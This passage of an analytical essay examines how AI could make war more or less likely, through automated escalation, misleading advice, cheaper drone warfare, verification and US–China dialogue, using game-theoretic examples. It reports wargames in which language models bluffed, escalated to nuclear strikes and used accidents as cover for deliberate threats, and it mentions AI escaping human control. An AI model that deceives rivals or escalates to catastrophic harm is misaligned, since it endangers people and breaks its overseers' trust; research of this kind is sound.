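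Haste also makes ordinary diplomacy harder. Negotiators may need days to work out a trade like the one between the river and the ridge. If A's leaders think they have 13 minutes, there is no time to find a deal, even though the range of acceptable deals is as wide as before.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Suppose A's and B's military systems automatically raise their forces' readiness when the other side does. A's system moves up 1.5 steps for every step B takes, and B's moves up 0.6 steps for every step A takes. If B moves up one step, A moves up 1.5, and B then moves up another 0.9. Each round is smaller than the one before, and the cycle dies out.

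If B's setting is 0.8 instead of 0.6, each round is 1.2 times as large as the last, and after ten rounds B's moves are about six times as large as its first. Neither government could discover this danger from its own setting alone, because the growth depends on the product of the two settings. If each round took a day, officials would notice and telephone each other, but if each took a second, the forces could be at full alert before anyone knew there was a crisis.

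AI could bring both armies to full alert even though neither side has made a demand. Of the ways AI could worsen a crisis, this one involves the least bargaining, since a state that automates a threat at least announces it in the hope of winning a concession. Once both armies are on full alert, each has more reason to fear a surprise attack, and the commitment problem returns.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study based on a 2023 wargame, offers a reason to think such "flash wars" would be rare. Because wars are uncommon, a system trained on past events should treat extra surveillance flights as routine rather than a sign of war. This argument is fair for systems trained on history, but it does not apply to one with a fixed rule, such as raising the alert whenever a radar station goes silent. The shortage of past wars also means that engineers have little data for testing how a system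 would behave in a real one.

### Advice that leaders trust too much

Even when people make every decision, they may rely on machines for the facts. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment, which is especially risky with AI systems that sound confident when they are wrong.

Suppose A again has to choose between a safe demand for 0.60 of the province and a risky one for 0.70. If B refuses the risky demand, the result is a war worth 0.50 to A. The risky demand is worthwhile if the chance that B accepts it is above 50 percent. An AI adviser estimates that chance at 80 percent, but it is really 40 percent. If A's leaders believe the adviser, they make the demand and face a 60 percent chance of war. If they know the adviser is often wrong, they may settle for 0.60. This is the usual kind of bargaining failure, caused by bad information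 about B's resolve.

Leaders may also miss a possible deal if the AI advising them leaves it out. Kimball fears that commanders under pressure will get a computer-generated menu of responses that omits more creative solutions. For example, a menu of military options would not have produced the agreement that returned the Sinai to Egypt.

Bad advice about targets could cause inadvertent escalation. An AI system might advise state A to destroy one of state B's radar stations because it directs air defences, even though B also uses it to watch for nuclear attack. B could then think that A was preparing to destroy its nuclear forces. Kimball writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. The danger therefore exists without AI, but automated targeting could make such strikes more common.

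### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

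On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear moves carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was accidental.

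Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear moves, which included both threats and attacks. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of moves.

Payne reports that 95 percent of games reached the level of tactical nuclear use. That count seems to include any move ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Threats to destroy cities rank above such a strike, so the share of games with an actual nuclear attack may be lower.

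The games included all three kinds of escalation. Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said the enemy was about to strike. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve, because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. Claude expected at most a demonstration explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In a third game, GPT-5.2 chose what it described as "controlled" nuclear strikes on military targets, but an accident turned them into all-out war.

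GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all of them against other models, but it won 75 percent of games with a deadline. A government that tested such a system only in slow crises might wrongly conclude that it was always restrained. Payne suspects that training to avoid harmful answers made GPT-5.2 cautious up to a point, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

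The models' announcements also became less reliable at higher levels of conflict. At low levels, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time, and at high levels it did so 60 percent of the time. Its opponents had access to this record but did not adjust.

### Whether the rules produced the result

Every game had a winner, and the rules made it hard for a model to do well by compromising. In general, the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and the other side lost the same amount. A side won outright if it took a five-point lead. Otherwise, the side that was ahead at the end won.

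Unlike a war over the province, nuclear strikes in Payne's game did little harm that counted toward the players' scores. They wore down both sides' forces but did not reduce the value of winning. Unless both sides launched everything on the same turn, the scoring barely penalized war, so almost no deal would have left both better off than fighting. A model could propose a ceasefire, but doing so would lose it territory if its rival fought on. Even if both sides stopped fighting, they could not sign a settlement that counted as a success for both.

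The briefings also gave the models reasons to escalate. In one scenario, allies would defect if the leader appeared weak. In another, the prize was control of mineral deposits, and no partial victory was possible. In a third, hesitation meant annihilation and success required nuclear action. The models also paid attention to the score. Claude, for example, wrote that its lead in territory put it "close to total victory".

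The rules may also explain much of GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline. If the side that is behind on the last turn loses everything, it risks nothing more by taking a desperate gamble. A real government that is losing a border dispute could still lose its cities if it escalated.

But the rules did not force the models to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use, even though one was slowly losing. Claude and Gemini escalated much faster under similar rules, so the speed of escalation depended partly on the model.

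The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence that AI systems would refuse a reasonable deal, because no such deal was available in the game. A better test would let the two sides agree to split the territory 0.62 to 0.38 and score nuclear war as a disaster for both. The misread signals are more worrying, since real leaders also have to guess what a rival's restraint means. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

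### Asking the same question five times

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested models on single decisions instead of whole games. The researchers, working on a project of CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and put them to eight models from American and Chinese developers. They varied which country the model was advising. In some versions of the crisis scenarios, they added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike. They asked every version five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

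In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended a nuclear attack in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, but nuclear attacks were much rarer in the benchmark than in Payne's games. Part of the difference may come from the number of decisions in each game. The two players in Payne's games together made about 31 decisions on average, and a 2 percent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in almost half of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the different situations and the pressure to win.

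When the models were asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases. The models were more consistent than this suggests, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would give it in all five runs only 44 percent of the time. More troubling, in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again could produce such different advice.

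Gemini was the most consistent model, but it recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences between countries may reflect their actual nuclear policies.

The 25 arms-control scenarios are more relevant to whether AI would help states reach agreements. In these, models had to recommend either cooperating with an agreement or refusing. GLM recommended refusing in 72 percent of answers and Gemini in 69 percent, while ERNIE recommended cooperating in 59 percent and GPT-5.2 in 56 percent. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it recommended refusing arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A government that chose a model for its restraint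 in a crisis could therefore find that it advised against treaties.

Some of those refusals may come from the multiple-choice format. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as real negotiators often would. The original options had left out the most promising deals, and Kimball fears that a computer-generated list of options would do the same.

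Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with more capable ones. The benchmark came after Payne's study and included newer versions of Claude and Gemini, but its results apply only to the versions it tested. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, prompts and answers, so other researchers can repeat the test on current models.

### How people compare

Neither study had a human comparison group, so the results are hard to judge. Experts disagree with one another about nuclear crises, and an expert asked the same question five times would remember the earlier answers.

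In an experiment cited by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, Max Lamparth and others gave national-security experts and language models the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The results are a reason to be cautious about handing decisions to AI, but the experiment dates from 2024, and it compared models with people deciding without AI advice. A human leader with an AI adviser might behave differently from either.

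A 2023 CSIS wargame examined how experienced people respond to a rival that uses AI. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, led a fictional nuclear state whose ally was under attack from a rival nuclear state. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. The rival followed a script that grew more violent over three rounds.

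Knowledge of the rival's AI had no statistically significant effect on the players' early crisis strategy, which parts of the rival's military network they attacked or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and none relied on force alone. CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

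The study cannot support such a strong conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so it did not compare a crisis involving AI with one without it. With so few players, it would probably have missed a difference as large as 30 versus 60 percent. People made every decision at human speed, so the study did not test the automated reactions that worry critics most.

The study does support a narrower point about uncertainty. In the last round, players who did not know about the rival's AI chose significantly heavier conventional strikes. Some argued that a strong blow would make up for what they did not know and discourage further fighting. The study made about six comparisons, so there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone. But the result fits the theory that private information, in this case about the rival's AI, makes war more likely.

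In the first round, players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest signals 10 times, compared with 4 times in the other group, though this difference was not part of a statistically significant pattern. They thought the rival's systems would notice even a weak signal. If they were right, AI could let states communicate resolve or restraint with smaller and safer moves.

Players also saw a danger in attacking a rival's communications. An AI system cut off from new information would give the rival's leaders outdated advice, and a partly automated system like the Soviet Perimeter might respond wrongly to the loss of contact.

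### Promises to keep people in control

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this in November 2024. In 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

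The later statement covers much more than nuclear weapons, which is useful because a nuclear crisis would probably begin with conventional fighting. But a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves every recommendation within seconds. Even full human control would prevent only the cases in which a machine acts alone. It would not correct a false alarm or a bad estimate of B's resolve, or give a leader more time.

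Kimball thinks human control is necessary but not enough, and points out that governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. He wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation.

Giving up prompt retaliation may help most, because it makes waiting less dangerous. In the false-alarm example, being attacked first was worth 0.40 to A, and A attacked if it thought the chance of an attack by B was above 9 percent. If A protected its forces well enough to raise that value to 0.55, it would attack only if the chance was above 29 percent. It would still attack on an alarm that was as likely to be true as false, but it would ignore many weaker warnings. This would work even if B never trusted A's promises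 about AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the follow-up talks as the first of their kind under Trump.

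In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

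*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and avoid misunderstandings. They do not limit what either country can build, and they include no verification or enforcement. They could therefore reduce inadvertent and accidental escalation but would do little to prevent a deliberate attack, including a preventive one by a state that feared falling behind.

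Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in discussing nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. China's foreign ministry said the three leaders had agreed to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the meeting might prove to be a turning point or a soon-forgotten photo opportunity.

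If players in the CSIS wargame struck harder because they did not understand their rival's AI, the United States and China could use their dialogue to explain in advance, in general terms, which decisions their systems support and where people step in. They could do this without revealing any particular system's weaknesses.

The incident channel would be harder to use well. If one of A's drones attacked B by mistake, A could call at once to say so, but A would also call it a mistake if the attack had been deliberate and it wanted B to hold back. In Payne's games, Claude sometimes planned to use its own accidents as cover for deliberate threats. B would have more reason to believe A if A also did something an attacker would not want to do, such as grounding its other drones and pulling nearby troops back from the border.

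## Whether easier settlement outweighs cheaper and faster war

Better information cut the chance of a war over the province from 1/3 to 1/8 when the losses from fighting stayed the same. AI will probably change those losses too, because states that use it to study their rivals will also put it in their weapons. Replacing soldiers with machines reduces the losses and so gives both governments less reason to avoid a war. This could outweigh all the help AI gives them in reaching a settlement.

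### How machines could make fighting cheaper

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Its owner risks fewer lives and doesn't need a trained pilot for every aircraft. The equipment can also be cheaper. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) puts the price of a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane at $17 million and a similarly capable Predator drone at just over $4 million, although the drone also needs support staff on the ground. Governments usually care more about the lives than the money. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump pointed out that nobody had been on board and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference".

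RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation from 2023, uses game theory to study a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects, reducing the economic cost of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would give America's competitors only slightly more reason to use force.

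A simple version of such a confrontation, with invented numbers, shows how slight changes could matter. A challenger wants a small country that A has promised to defend, and values it at 1. If A stays out, the challenger wins but suffers war losses of 0.20, for a net gain of 0.80. If A fights, the challenger has a 0.3 chance of winning and suffers war losses of 0.50, for an average net loss of 0.20. It therefore attacks if it thinks the chance that A will stay out is above 20 percent. If robots reduce the challenger's war losses to 0.10 and 0.35, it gains 0.90 if A stays out and loses 0.05 on average if A fights, so it attacks if it thinks the chance that A will stay out is above about 5 percent. A promise that A is 90 percent likely to keep would have deterred the challenger before the change, but not after it. The small country could still offer concessions, but it may not know how far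 the challenger's war losses have fallen.

The dissertation advises the United States to use new technology to improve its chances of winning and to make mobilising cheaper, and to focus less on reducing the economic cost of fighting. In the example, cheaper mobilisation would help if it convinced the challenger that A was more than 95 percent likely to fight. The dissertation also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention, and that moral arguments had more influence. The political benefits of fighting with machines may therefore be smaller than the theory suggests, at least in Russia.

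### What drones have shown so far

Most drones still have human operators, so they are an imperfect guide to autonomous weapons, but they already keep their owner's forces out of danger. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, asked people to imagine that their country was in a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* gives these results for 259 Americans:

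| Share who approved of | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending their own aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | 42% |
| Shooting down the rival's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| Shooting down the rival's next aircraft after losing one of their own | 23% | 64% |

If we treat these shares as probabilities, the chance that one side sends an aircraft and the other shoots it down is 37 percent with drones and 19 percent with crewed aircraft. The chance that this happens and the first side then retaliates is about 9 percent with drones and 12 percent with crewed aircraft. So drones would lead to about twice as many shootdowns but slightly fewer reprisals. This is only a rough guide, since governments don't base these decisions on opinion polls.

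The result may not apply to every country. CNAS also surveyed 263 people in India, who were much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. They were a little more willing to retaliate for a crewed aircraft, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. CNAS suggests decades of clashes over Kashmir may explain this. Between rivals like India and Pakistan, more drone incidents could lead to more reprisals.

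People with military experience reacted much as the Americans in the survey did. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 of them into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a drone, and none of them recommended military strikes. For the other three it was a plane with four people on board, and all three recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that lost the plane. But the teams had no live opponent, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that a state might respond more forcefully if it kept losing drones.

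Russia behaved similarly in 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Drone strikes rose from 421 in 2018 to 4,957 in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. Deaths rose more slowly, to just over 3,000 in 2023, so the average number killed per strike fell from about 2.7 to 0.6. These figures include attacks by armed groups as well as states, and they can't show how many of the attacks would have happened without drones.

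Keeping soldiers safe also makes resolve harder to judge. A government that sends machines may be determined to win or unwilling to lose anyone, and Lindsay points out that its rival can't tell which. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes wargames in which teams sometimes chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because sending a crew showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (2023) adds that states have been so secretive about their armed drones that rivals may interpret the same flight differently. Cheaper weapons could therefore add to the uncertainty that other uses of AI reduce.

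### Combining better information with cheaper war

In the earlier model, where A makes one demand without knowing B's cost of fighting, the chance of war is 3/4 − (m + a)/(4w). This chance depends only on the ratio of the combined cost of fighting, m + a, to A's uncertainty, w.

| | A's cost (a) | B's expected cost (m) | Uncertainty (w) | Chance of war | Average loss from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
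| Before AI | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1/3 | 0.050 |
| Better information | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1/8 | 0.020 |
| Better information and much cheaper war | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3/8 | 0.033 |
| Cost and uncertainty both a third lower | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.033 |

Once fighting becomes much cheaper, war is more likely than it was before AI, even though state A knows more about state B. If the combined cost of fighting and A's uncertainty about B both fall by a third, the two changes cancel out.

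The last column multiplies the chance of war by what the two states would lose in it. When AI greatly reduces the losses from war, the states fight more often than before AI, but their average loss is about a third lower. People could therefore disagree about whether AI had helped, depending on whether they want fewer wars or less destruction. The figures include only the losses that the two governments count, so they may leave out many civilian deaths.

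Cheaper weapons can also narrow A's uncertainty about B's cost of war. Before AI, B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.30. If new weapons halved every value in that range, B's cost would lie between 0 and 0.15, and A's estimate could be wrong by only half as much. If A's cost also halved, the chance of war would stay at 1/3 even if intelligence did not improve. But lower costs would not resolve a disagreement about who would win.

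This is a toy model in which A makes a single demand, neither state is growing stronger, and there are no false alarms or advantages from striking first. The model also allows AI to reduce every cost of war, although replacing soldiers with robots would not make a nuclear attack on a capital less destructive. If a war over the province carried a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, and each state considered nuclear war as bad as losing 5 provinces, the risk would add 0.05 to each side's cost. In the case of much cheaper war, this would raise the combined cost to 0.25 and reduce the chance of war from 3/8 to 1/8.

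### Leaders who do not bear the losses

The discussion so far applies to governments that weigh all of their countries' losses. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli consider leaders who would receive a larger share of the gains from war than of the losses. If neither leader has this bias and the two countries can enforce a peace treaty, some payment from one country to the other will prevent war. If the bias is strong enough, there may be no payment that prevents it.

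If A's leader feels only a fifth of the country's losses, A acts as though its cost of fighting were 0.02. With better information and unchanged weapons, the chance of war is then 32.5 percent instead of 12.5 percent, so the leader's bias cancels almost all of the reduction from AI. Replacing soldiers with machines could strengthen the bias, because fewer bereaved families would blame the leader and fewer soldiers could refuse to fight.

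A leader may also go to war to stay in office. Suppose A's leader would lose power after any compromise over the province but keep it after a victory, and values power as much as half the province. With a 0.6 chance of winning, war is worth an extra 0.30 to the leader, who would refuse any share below 0.80. B will concede at most 0.75, so no deal is possible. At the original costs of war, a deal is ruled out if the leader values power at more than about two-fifths of the province. If AI halves those costs, the threshold falls to just over a fifth.

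Other leaders start wars because they expect an easy victory. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that attackers often base this expectation on new technology. Germany's railways and modern industry helped convince its leaders in 1914 that they could defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. In 1941 Hitler was so confident that he sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy. AI could encourage similar hopes by seeming to offer a quick way to eliminate an enemy's leaders.

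A leader who wrongly expects war to cost 0.02 behaves exactly like one who feels only a fifth of a real cost of 0.10. The Brookings commentary discusses only wars that happened, so we can't use it to estimate how often new weapons lead to overconfident attacks. We would also need to count the leaders who had such weapons and chose not to attack.

### How the effect depends on the rivals

The effect of AI will vary between pairs of rivals. The table below assumes that AI reduces A's uncertainty from 0.15 to 0.10 in each case but changes the costs of war differently. The nuclear powers again face a 1 percent risk that a war over the province will become nuclear.

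| Rivals | Effect of AI on the cost of fighting | Combined cost before and after | Chance of war before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nuclear powers | Cheaper conventional fighting for both | 0.35, then 0.25 | 1/6, then 1/8 |
| A strong state and a weak one | 0.05 lower for the strong, 0.05 higher for the weak | 0.25, then 0.25 | 1/3, then 1/8 |
| Two regional rivals without nuclear weapons | Cheaper for both | 0.25, then 0.15 | 1/3, then 3/8 |

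Between nuclear powers, the risk of retaliation, which Fearon expects to survive even a large lead in AI, keeps the expected damage from war high. This risk offers much less protection against small clashes. If a border skirmish had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of a skirmish would rise slightly, from about 32 to 35 percent. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) discusses the underlying theory that nuclear weapons prevent all-out war but make limited conflict between their owners more likely.

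Nuclear powers also differ in how safely they are likely to use AI. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that states confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could lead to escalation at machine speed. By that argument, the states with the most vulnerable nuclear forces would take the greatest risks with automation.

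A weak state facing a strong one may avoid war by giving up more. In the table's second case, A's best demand rises from 0.70 to 0.725 of the province, and B usually accepts. Amy Zegart, a political scientist quoted by Stanford, thinks armed drones will help states pressure rivals without them, because a state that can keep fighting cheaply can credibly threaten to do so.

There are good reasons to doubt that the weak state would give in so readily. It may take the use of machines as a sign that its enemy fears casualties, and hit back somewhere else. Lindsay cites evidence that militants targeted by drones tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. The strong state may also overestimate its weapons. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed yet again in the war on Iran, even with the help of AI.

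Cheaper war is most dangerous for two regional rivals that can both buy drones but have no nuclear weapons to deter each other. Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues that armed drones played a dominant and perhaps decisive part in recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine. *The drone revolution?* cites a more cautious early assessment by Joël Postma, who found that drones were not the single decisive factor in Nagorno-Karabakh because they cannot hold territory. If Postma is right, drones may reduce the cost of starting a war more than the cost of winning it, and that is when leaders become overconfident.

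Some countries belong in more than one row. India and Pakistan are regional rivals with nuclear weapons, so AI could make small clashes between them more likely while the risk of nuclear war still discourages large ones.

### Which tools would arrive first

A state can buy drones or automate its targeting without asking its rival, but it needs the rival's consent to install an AI auditor in the rival's laboratories. Both states would also have to agree before an AI enforcer could take control of their weapons. The tools that make war cheaper may therefore arrive years before those that make promises easier to trust.

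Whether AI does more harm than good could depend on how long reliable verification takes to follow cheaper weapons. Suppose the risk of war is 1 percent a year without AI. Both states get cheaper weapons immediately, which raises the risk to 2 percent, and it falls to 0.5 percent once they also have reliable verification.

| When verification arrives | Chance of war within ten years |
|---|---|
| Neither technology ever arrives | 9.6% |
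| After two years | 7.7% |
| After five years | 11.8% |

In this example, AI makes war less likely over the decade only if verification arrives within about three years and four months.

The order isn't fixed, however, because a state can also adopt some peaceful uses of AI by itself. A could use it to check whether an alarm is false, or to search for trades that it might offer B. R&D World quotes researchers who argue that even drones could reassure both sides in a border dispute by showing that neither is trying to take territory by force. But better warning and surveillance may also improve a state's targeting, so B can't be sure that A will use them only for defence.

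A frightening incident could persuade rivals to cooperate sooner. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage notes that the superpowers developed nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how easily they could miscalculate. He wants governments to agree on AI safeguards before a similar scare. Cory Alpert makes a similar case in *US v China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article that describes Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 as an opportunity to put meaningful guard rails in place.

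### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how quickly states should pass through this dangerous period. Kreps wants to shorten it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that governments will see one another's abilities more clearly if AI develops quickly and openly.

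The comparison is not very favourable to her conclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union both developed nuclear weapons within a few years, but this did not give them a shared understanding of the danger, and most of these crises came afterwards.

Brundage expects fast competition to cause crises, including "flash wars" between automated systems and attacks on a rival that seems close to a breakthrough. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. By 2025, outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He notes that the Cold War became fairly stable only after long work on diplomacy and nuclear strategy, while AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months.

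The disagreement depends partly on how much a faster transition raises the yearly risk of war. If the transition takes ten years and the risk is 1 percent a year, the total risk is 9.6 percent. A five-year transition has about the same total risk if the yearly risk doubles to 2 percent, but a total risk of 14.1 percent if it triples to 3 percent. Kreps is right only if halving the length of the transition less than doubles the yearly risk.

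Brundage's argument seems stronger. A sudden shift of power leaves less time for concessions than a gradual one of the same size, and a state that expects to win a race has little reason to be open about its progress. Kreps recognizes the second problem, and assumes that governments can at least observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress. She also assumed in 2025 that fully general AI was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's much shorter forecast, so governments may have little choice about a fast transition, though they can still choose how much to tell each other during it.

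### What analysts expect overall

Four researchers at RAND, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, are fairly optimistic. Their article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* considers these possibilities:

- AI gives a state an advantage that tempts it to attack.
- A state attacks early because it fears that AI will strengthen its rival.
- AI makes aggression seem cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a war to distract the public.
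- An AI system takes military action by accident or escapes human control.
- AI gives leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

According to RAND, none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further safeguards.

These are good reasons to expect any one crisis to end peacefully, but they apply less strongly to regional rivals without nuclear weapons, or to leaders who need a war to stay in office. AI might also weaken some of the safeguards, for example by leaving people less time to oversee a decision.

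A major war could also remain unlikely even if AI made it much more likely. If the annual risk rose from 0.5 to 1 percent, peace would still be by far the most probable outcome in any given year, but the chance of war over 20 years would rise from about 10 to 18 percent. Burdette and his colleagues could therefore be right that AI probably won't cause a major war, and those who warn that it increases the danger could be right too.

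Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think current systems are already dangerous enough to start one. They expect AI to amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The simulated crises partly support the fear of escalation, though the models in those games played leaders rather than advising them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too preoccupied with imaginary disasters to notice a real scare between nuclear powers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon and that people remain the greater danger.

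Numerical forecasts of the net effect are scarce. Delaney's figure of about 25 percent isn't a forecast of war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, partly because of fears about AI in nuclear decisions, but the clock is a symbolic warning, not a probability. A useful forecast would estimate how much a particular use of AI changes the chance of war between particular rivals over a fixed number of years.
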